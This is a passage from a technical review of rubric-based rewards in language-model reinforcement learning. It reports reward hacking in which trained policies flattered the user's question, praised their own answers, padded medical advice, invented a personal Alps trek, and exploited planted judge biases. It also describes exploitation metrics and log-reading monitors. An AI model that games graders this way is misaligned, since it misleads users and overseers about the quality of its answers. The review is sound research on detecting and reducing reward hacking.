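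Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help judges recognize a bad answer. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had a model make a worse version of each, for instance by removing a warning or adding an outdated claim. With a rubric, judges of every size picked the better version more often, and small judges improved most. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but the worse answers didn't come from training against the judge, and nobody polished them to compensate for their flaws.

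The overlap between reward and test can be even closer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts that the researchers left out of training but used to choose which version of the policy to keep. Answers became 33% shorter, so rubric rewards don't always encourage padding. Without an evaluation outside the rubric, we can't tell whether the policy cut padding or useful content that no criterion covered.

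### Gains in style and losses elsewhere

A larger project at Ant Group used rubrics mainly to improve writing style and emotional tone. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, 2025) collected more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,000 examples. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. More than a third of that gain came from a 13-point rise on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades other models' writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain was 3.9 points.

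The paper compares the trained model with the original and with the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but not with a copy trained on a holistic reward. The result therefore shows that training with rubrics can improve these scores, but not that it works better than training with a holistic reward. The abstract says that general and reasoning abilities were preserved, which is true on average, but scores fell by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

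Its IFEval score also fell, by 1.9 points. Although *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the model as a comparison for its own method, its results agree with the original team's. The trained model improved on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, but did worse than the original model on IFEval and a second instruction-following test.

Huang and colleagues call this conflict a "seesaw effect". Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by about 6 points, and training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered an emotional intelligence score by 2.2. They trained on strict instructions first and open-ended tasks later, which reduced the declines but did not eliminate them. The conflict resembles the competition between relevance and completeness in Fine-Grained RLHF,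 but here it occurs between whole rubrics.

Huang and colleagues left open how rubrics would work alongside rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct answers in mathematics. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, later researchers combined rubric rewards for open-ended questions with verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer, and the combination outperformed either reward alone. Others wrote rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

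### Exploitation that developers noticed

Two of these projects ran into reward hacking before they finished. In early checklist experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added the same maximum-weight item to every checklist, to check whether the response addressed the request directly and without unnecessary material. They don't report how common the overviews were or how far the new item reduced them.

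This is notable because the policy had little opportunity to exploit the judge. The judge scored pairs of answers that the original model had written before training began, and the policy learned from those fixed preferences. If the policy discovered a new trick during training, the judge couldn't reward it because it never scored the new answers. Gunjal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues had the judge score new answers throughout training, which gives a policy much more opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

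Huang and colleagues report that their policy learned to exploit particular criteria early in training. They examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, found recurring patterns, and added a separate check for two of them: praise for the user's question at the start and praise for the answer itself. An answer with either one received a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. They say that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures with and without the check. The check also blocks only patterns that someone has already found.

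One of their examples suggests what such a check can miss. The style rubric calls for a genuine voice, restrained emotion, short, plain sentences and concrete sensory detail. When prompted with "When in your life have you felt the most alive?", the original model explains that it has no personal experiences and invites the user to reflect on theirs. The trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and says its body was "a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as a more human-like answer. A user who wanted fiction might agree, but the answer is untrue and its language isn't restrained. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to mark claims of this kind as errors, whereas this rubric has no criterion against them and rewards the policy for making invented experiences sound authentic.

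None of these experiments tracked rubric scores against an independent measure of quality as training continued. Fan and Yoon did so with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found the reward kept rising while scores from three stronger judges declined.

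## What happens when a model is trained hard against a rubric

Either errors in the judging or gaps in the criteria could make a policy's reward rise while stronger judges' scores fall. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment to tell these causes apart.

### One judge for training and three for checking

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt and went through the set five times. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a single judge credited. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with the same training settings.

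Every 25 training steps, three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to score the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. They never supplied a reward, so the policy couldn't learn their particular weaknesses.

GPT-4o-mini was already unreliable before training. It agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of each. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly denied it on 4.4%.

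### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measure how much of what the policy has just learned is undeserved. Their exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$ is

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}(t)\,J_{ik}(t)}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}(t)},$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. $J_{ik}(t)$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it.

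Suppose the policy is answering the man whose father may be having a heart attack, and the training judge starts to credit four more criteria: calling an ambulance (weight 5), further symptoms (2), allergies and medicines (2) and a follow-up visit (1). The answer only recommends a doctor's appointment next week, so all three reference judges reject the ambulance credit. Two of them also reject the symptoms credit, but it doesn't count as exploitation because the third accepts it. The exploitation rate is the weight of the ambulance credit divided by the total weight of the new credits, or $5/10 = 50\%$. A false credit left over from an earlier checkpoint wouldn't count as exploitation either, because it isn't new.

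| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A rise in the share of new credits that are undeserved is more informative than the starting level, because a judge that often gives undeserved credit will do so whether or not the policy has learned to exploit it. But the share can also rise because the policy is making fewer real improvements. If a checkpoint with 61 deserved and 39 undeserved new credits is followed by one with 21 deserved and 39 undeserved, the share goes from 39% to 65% with no increase in undeserved credit.

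The scores are stronger evidence that the policy exploited GPT-4o-mini. The policy's reward kept rising after the reference judges' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and kept almost all of that gain.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout*, which also came partly from Scale AI. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check its answers to HealthBench's hardest prompts. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. They note that a judge being too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. In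 science, the score from Claude dropped by more than 21 points after its peak, though part of that drop may come from truncation, because every late answer hit the length limit.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the results could be partly due to chance. However, when they repeated the GPT-4o-mini run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points from a similar start, even though the larger policies earned higher scores from the reference judges.

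The low but persistent rates under GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret, because the reference judges may not be more accurate than the judge they check. In a separate test on about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, the three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Requiring all three reference judges to agree gave 80.5 and 80.3, no better than the best single judge.

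Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as a lower bound, since a credit counts as false only if all three reference judges reject it. That works if the judges' errors are independent, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies share many errors. Some of the remaining 15% to 28% may therefore be deserved credit that all three judges wrongly reject. The expert test used answers from older GPT-4 models, so it is also unclear how well any of these judges handle answers optimized to score well with a judge.

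### How judges give undeserved credit

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge newly credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them. For example, a criterion might require both a diagnosis and a way to confirm it, and the answer gives only the diagnosis.
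- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. It might infer a warning from the general tone, or accept a recommendation without the required reason.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely. It accepted a related idea in place of the right one, or gave credit because the answer was on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are basic limitations of rubric judging rather than blind spots of one model. But their method may have exaggerated the similarity. They told GPT-5.4 to describe the logical structure of each failure without its subject matter, which makes different mistakes sound alike. The types also overlap, since a recommendation without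 its required reason is also a two-part criterion only half met.

If the proportions really are stable, the policy is learning to write more of the nearly right text that the judge already accepted, rather than finding ever stranger tricks. Fan and Yoon explain why training can favour such text. If a judge credits a vague statement as readily as the required instruction, a vague answer that meets one more minor criterion scores higher.

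### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to prove which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a bias of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b,$$

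where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The bonus acts like the halo term $h$ in the earlier model, because it raises the total whichever criteria the answer meets.

Each of the eight runs trained Qwen3-4B on either instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset or HealthBench, with one of four planted preferences. The policy exploited the planted preference in six runs. The last column of the table gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any run. A ratio above 1 means the preferred feature was more common in answers that did the task well than in answers that didn't.

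| Training data | Planted preference | Exploitation begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Praise for the answer itself | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 0.53 |

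Within each dataset, the policy found a preference sooner if its feature tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the feature along with the good work, until the feature is common enough for the bonus to reinforce it on its own. Length probably has the same advantage, since it often accompanies thoroughness. However, there were only six runs, and the pattern is less regular across the two datasets.

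The policy didn't exploit blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) supports this explanation with a judge of mathematics answers that accepted any final answer not written in the required box. One policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. In another run, exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A training run without exploitation therefore doesn't prove that the judge is safe to use with a different policy.

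The planted biases also damaged the policies' abilities. Training on VerInstruct with the clean reward raised the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three policies that exploited a bias scored 23.7 to 27.3. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training that led the policy to praise its own answers lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored higher than the policy trained with the clean reward, 10.5 to 8.5, even though it had become worse at following instructions.

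CHERRL shows that a bias in a rubric judge can cause reward hacking, since the added bonus is the only difference from the clean runs. It doesn't show how often ordinary judges have biases this large. The clean score also comes from a language model, which may have its own biases.

### Knowing when to stop

If exploitation grows with training, a developer could stop early, but running three expensive judges at every checkpoint often costs too much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which is computed in three steps using only the policy's own probabilities.

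1. The policy sees the prompt and the rubric together and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. The same policy calculates how probable it finds each answer, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt.
3. The gap is the average difference between the two.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

where $y$ is an answer written with rubric $C$ in view and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. Suppose that the average is $-0.6$ with the rubric and $-0.9$ without it. The gap is then $-0.3$. As the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it, the gap moves toward zero.

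Within each run, the gap correlated with the reference judges' scores at .91 to .97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they gave developers no reason to stop early. Stopping at the gap's peak had little practical benefit, though. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, it gave a reference reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, while continuing until the training judge's score peaked gave one only 0.45% to 1.81% below.

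The untrained policy earned 0.75 of the available reward from the reference judges when it could see the medical rubrics. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never earned more than 0.38 without them. So the model could already satisfy most criteria when told what they were. Training has to teach it to guess what is on a hidden list, and one way to do that is to mention everything that might be on it.

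Training logs offer another way to detect exploitation. Wang and colleagues had a language-model agent search the logs of the six exploited CHERRL runs, without telling it about the planted preference or the clean score. The agent's estimate of when exploitation began was within 16 steps of the actual start in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors, which read a fixed sample of answers one step at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Since every log contained exploitation, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

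### Better with the rubric, worse without it

GPT-OSS-120B's medical run looked successful by all of these measures. The exploitation rate stayed low, HealthBench scores held up, and the self-internalization gap kept narrowing until the end. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the reference judges compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

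The self-internalization gap couldn't have revealed this, because it measures how close the policy is to answers written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric is incomplete, the gap will improve as the policy learns to write answers with the same omissions.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
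| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges rated the trained policy lower overall, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Using a better judge during training reduced the loss in overall quality. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B more than halved the loss in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science.

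However, these judges were given criteria. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table, with special attention to factual correctness. The judges were also supposed to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, so these instructions counted against it. The instructions are reasonable for judging medical advice, but the 78.4% reflects them as well as the judges' unprompted opinion.

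The drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a higher rate of false claims, though a patient would still read more false statements. The scale depends on the number of false claims, with five or more earning the lowest score, so a longer answer will tend to score lower even if the same share of its claims is false. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through training, answers that met more of the criteria for including something made more claims (a correlation of .44) and more false ones (.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting those criteria ($-.01$).

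The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts. Among the 718 prompts where a majority of judges picked a winner both with and without the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 68% when they had the rubric and the untrained model on 57% when they didn't.

A separate group has reproduced the reversal on the original prompts. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub with a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, the trained model beat the untrained one only 3.1% of the time in medicine and 38.6% in science. Medical answers had grown from about 2,400 to 9,200 characters. The replication is not fully independent, because it reused the original rubrics and the same instructions for the rubric-free judge.

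Ryu and colleagues also trained a medical policy on a holistic reward, in which the same training judge compared each whole answer with one from the untrained model. That policy won 65.4% of rubric-free comparisons, far more than the policy trained on separate criteria. It covered 27.5% of the rubric, less than the other policy's 35.7% but more than the untrained model's 22.6%. This is direct evidence that splitting a judgment can make a reward easier to exploit. But the holistic judge had instructions to consider whether the content was necessary and correct, as well as how much of the rubric it covered. The rubric reward mostly measured coverage, so the two rewards differed in what they measured as well as in whether they split the judgment.

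The medical reversal also appears under criteria written by physicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B three times from different random seeds. On average, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model still applied those criteria, but it did not help choose them. When a user writes only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replies with almost 11,000 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

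In other subjects, the result can depend almost entirely on the judge. The table shows what percentage of the time two rubric-free judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, one judge almost always prefers the trained policy and the other almost always prefers the untrained model, so a developer who consulted only one would draw a confident conclusion that the other contradicts. In writing, both judges prefer the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse when they are judged without a rubric, although the judges may be rewarding polish. The medical finding is much more secure because it holds across several judges, two base models and the physicians' criteria.

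### Rewards for including and for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from what the rubrics ask for. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Nearly half of the total weight was for stating specific facts, and only 3.6% was for criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was correct.

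The policy's behaviour changed as expected from this imbalance. During training with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The share met rose by only 12.5 points for criteria that required a specific fact. Ryu and colleagues also found that the share of presence-based criteria met rose, by 15.0 points, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell by 3.2 points.

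Across checkpoints for the same prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of .53), while meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length. Comparing answers within each prompt matters because a hard prompt can produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the connection.

These figures are correlational. Many things change together as training continues, and nobody varied the balance of criteria to see whether the reversal would disappear. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on absence, and the reversal was weaker there. But its prompts also differ, and the policy trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases.

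Ryu and colleagues changed the balance, with disappointing results. In one run, they had a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria. In another, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The table shows the percentage of rubric-free comparisons in which the resulting policies beat the untrained model.

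| Reward | RubricHub medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3 | 18.5 |

These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the balance of weights is the whole problem. A larger change in the weights, or better criteria, might still help. A judge may also be bad at applying absence-based criteria. The training judge's verdicts on whether each part of an answer was necessary correlated at only .53 with those of stronger models.

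Yes-or-no criteria have another weakness in long answers. An answer with one false claim already fails a criterion that requires every claim to be correct, so a second false claim doesn't lower its score further. Adding another paragraph can still earn points on other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the medical reversal to this kind of trade between criteria.

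## Combining criterion scores into one reward

A weighted sum allows such trades because a point is worth the same whichever criterion it comes from. Stricter rules prevent some of the trades, but they often leave the policy with less to learn from and magnify the judge's mistakes. With any of these rules, computing the reward takes almost no compute compared with writing and judging the answers. The total compute needed for training depends on how often the sampled answers receive different rewards.

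### Six rules for the same verdicts

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of them critical. A focused answer meets the critical criterion and four others, while a broad answer meets all except the critical one. In the table, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $s_c$ is the verdict on the critical criterion. For the grouped AND, the criteria form groups of three, three and four, and $W_g$ is the total weight of group $g$. The focused answer meets all three criteria in the group that contains the critical one.

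| Rule | Reward | Focused answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $S = \sum_k w_k s_k$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | $\min_k s_k$ | 0 | 0 |
| Product | $\prod_k s_k$ | 0 | 0 |
| Hard gate | $s_c\,S$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grouped AND | $\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} s_k$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Constrained optimization | $S + \lambda s_c$ | $0.5 + \lambda$ | 0.9 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum and the product are the same all-or-nothing rule, and neither can rank two answers that each fail at least one criterion. With partial scores, the minimum counts only the worst criterion, while the product shrinks with every score below 1, so ten scores of 0.9 give about 0.35.

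Only the hard gate ranks the focused answer first without further tuning. It would also fix the rubric for the father's case, where a gate on the ambulance row gives the dangerous answer a score of 0 and the right answer a score of 0.50.

The grouped AND still ranks the broad answer first, by the same margin as the sum, because each answer loses credit for two criteria. The focused answer loses the two it meets outside the critical group, and the broad answer loses the two it meets inside it. If the other criteria have a weight of 1 each, the critical one needs a weight above 5 for the focused answer to win under either rule. With grouping, an answer can no longer make up for a missed criterion with others in the same group, but it can still make up for a failed group with credit from other groups.

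Constrained optimization maximizes the expected sum while requiring the policy to meet the critical criterion often enough, say in 95% of answers. A common way to enforce this is to raise the multiplier $\lambda$ when the policy falls short and lower it when the policy exceeds the requirement. The result is a weighted sum in which the weight on the critical criterion is adjusted automatically. In the example, the focused answer wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. However, the requirement applies to an average, so the policy may still fail in 5% of answers, and these could be the ones that deal with the hardest emergencies. Someone also has to set the threshold. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that an earlier constrained method by Moskovitz and colleagues relied on ground-truth queries to find it.

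### What strict rules cost in training

Algorithms that compare several answers to the same prompt learn nothing from a prompt if every answer gets the same reward. Suppose a policy meets each of the ten criteria with a probability of 0.7, independently, and writes eight answers per prompt. The product gives a nonzero reward to only 2.8% of answers, so all eight get zero on about 80% of prompts. Under the grouped AND, all eight get zero on fewer than one prompt in 7,000. Under a gate, the rate depends on how often the policy meets the critical criterion. If it does so only 20% of the time, all eight answers get zero on about 17% of prompts.

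*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) describes this problem for rewards that score the final outcome of a reasoning task as 0 or 1. Most groups of answers carried no useful signal, and summing separate rubric verdicts worked better. The comparison is only an analogy for an all-or-nothing rubric, because the outcome reward and the summed reward did not check the same criteria.

Strict rules also magnify wrongful rejections. If a judge wrongly rejects each criterion 5% of the time, an answer that meets all ten gets zero from the product 40% of the time but loses only 0.05 on average under the sum. A gate makes the whole reward depend on just one verdict, but a wrongful rejection there removes the whole reward, and a wrongful acceptance can be just as serious. If the judge accepts advice to see a doctor next week as a call for an ambulance, the dangerous answer earns full marks.

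Yet an all-or-nothing reward sometimes works best. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) warns that both this reward and the share of criteria met have problems when used to train instruction following. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared them and reported scores of 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. It suggests that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the policy to satisfy every criterion. Benchmarks of this kind also give credit only when every criterion is met, so the result may partly reflect a match between the reward and the test. An all-or-nothing reward also requires a policy that satisfies every criterion fairly often, since otherwise the policy would rarely receive any reward.

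Some developers soften the gate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model that answers questions about images, with a reward of

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}}\; m_{\text{format}} \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k,$$

where $\tilde s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, rescaled within the group of sampled answers. The content mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more earn only partial credit, and 1 otherwise. The format mask is 0 for faults such as repetition loops. One partly met essential criterion therefore doesn't wipe out the reward. Across three training sets, the method raised the average on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over a reward that only checked the final answer. But it also changed what the judge could see and had programs check many criteria, so the gain can't be credited to the gate.

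### What grouping pays for

The grouped AND ranks the two example answers the same way the sum does, but it gives the policy a different incentive. If a group of weight $W$ has three criteria that the policy meets independently with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, its expected contribution is $W p_1 p_2 p_3$. Raising $p_1$ therefore increases that contribution at a rate of $W p_2 p_3$.

Suppose a policy meets each of two easy criteria with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.2. Under grouping, raising the probability of meeting the hard criterion increases the expected reward by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of the group's weight per unit of probability, compared with $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ for each easy one. With an equally weighted sum, the increase would be 0.33 for each criterion. Grouping therefore gives a policy that already manages the easy parts of an emergency answer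 much more reward for learning the hard part.

This can also weaken or misdirect the incentive. If all three probabilities are 0.2, the incentive to improve on each criterion is only 0.04 of the group's weight, far less than under the sum. The incentive is largest for the criterion that the policy is least likely to meet, which may be an obscure laboratory test instead of the ambulance. Grouping a critical criterion with easy ones helps, but a developer has to know in advance which criteria are critical and which are easy.

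### Why changing the weights often does little

Several experiments found little benefit from tuning the weights in the sum, although raising the weights of important criteria would be the simplest repair. The policy also did no worse when Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge chose for each task with one fixed set. The fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher across three models, and usefulness differed by at most 1 point in either direction.

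Nominal weights may also fail to control how much each criterion matters. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give continuous scores. The reward gain $\Delta_k$ of criterion $k$ is the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's real influence on the expected reward is $w_k \Delta_k$, where $w_k$ is its nominal weight. Suppose a judge's scores on a spelling criterion average 0.9 for answers that meet it and 0.1 for answers that don't, while its scores on a medical urgency criterion average 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so with equal weights spelling has four times as much influence.

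Rescaling the scores so that every gap is the same size can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this with the true labels, the share of answer sets that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gap also enlarges the noise in that criterion's scores. The share was 31.4% when the original scores were turned into yes-or-no verdicts, which produce many ties.

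Their solution, which limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, ranked answers more accurately than the other methods they tried. However, they define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so the broad answer in the example would count as the better one. The study shows how to reproduce an equal-weight count more faithfully. Limiting each criterion's influence could even weaken a critical criterion.

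### The log-sigmoid transformation

Another repair gives diminishing returns to a quality that is already good enough. Wang and colleagues start with separate reward models for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each trained on comparisons. They replace each score $r_i$ with

$$u_i(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference on that property, which is their definition of "good". Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum of the $u_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every property. This makes the sum behave like a logical AND.

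The step assumes the judgments are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed. A rater whose overall impression influences every judgment would violate this assumption.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Each answer's raw scores add up to 4.39, so an ordinary sum ranks them equally. The chance of beating the reference on both properties is 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second. With the weight on the drift penalty set to 1, the transformed reward raises the first answer's probability relative to the second's by an extra factor of 1.8 in the trained policy.

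The transformation also weakens the incentive to perfect a property that is already good. Improving an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably, so the raw reward would push the policy strongly toward a difference that may be noise.

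Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of several weighted sums, scoring the answers with a larger reward model that was not used in training. The transformed sum did better at every amount of drift from the starting model. It also did better when they picked the best of several sampled answers, where little reward hacking can occur, so the AND-like behaviour seems to have benefits beyond reducing reward hacking. In the runs with a single reward, the transformation made the policy less likely to use lists or to tell people to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the raw reward encouraged. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the training reward models and may share some of their errors.

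The main extra work is finding the reference scores. A stock refusal was enough for harmlessness, but for helpfulness Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained models to predict the distribution of their scores. This step was necessary because using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

If applied to a rubric, the method would need a judge that gives probabilities, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It would also limit, but not eliminate, how much other criteria can compensate for a low score on one. A critical criterion with a probability of 0.01 lowers the reward by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Nine other criteria could make that up if each rose from 0.6 to 1, but they could not add any more than that.

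### False credit propagation

Some criteria, such as the one on easing the father's discomfort, deserve credit only if another criterion is met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false credit propagation" for cases where a sum counts a reward or penalty without checking the condition it depends on. This error can occur even when the judge is right about every criterion, because the sum treats the criteria as independent.

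Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of the dependencies in each rubric before training. A prerequisite link means that one criterion supports another, and an activation link means that the second applies only if the first holds. The method then adjusts the judge's score $p_i$ for each criterion to

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where $\text{Pa}(i)$ contains the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if $j$ fails. By default, it is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

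In the father's case, suppose the ambulance row is a strong prerequisite for the rows on medicines, easing the discomfort, and the follow-up visit. The dangerous answer then keeps only 1 of the 5 points it earned from these rows, so its reward falls from $9/14 \approx 0.64$ to $5/14 \approx 0.36$, below the right answer's 0.50.

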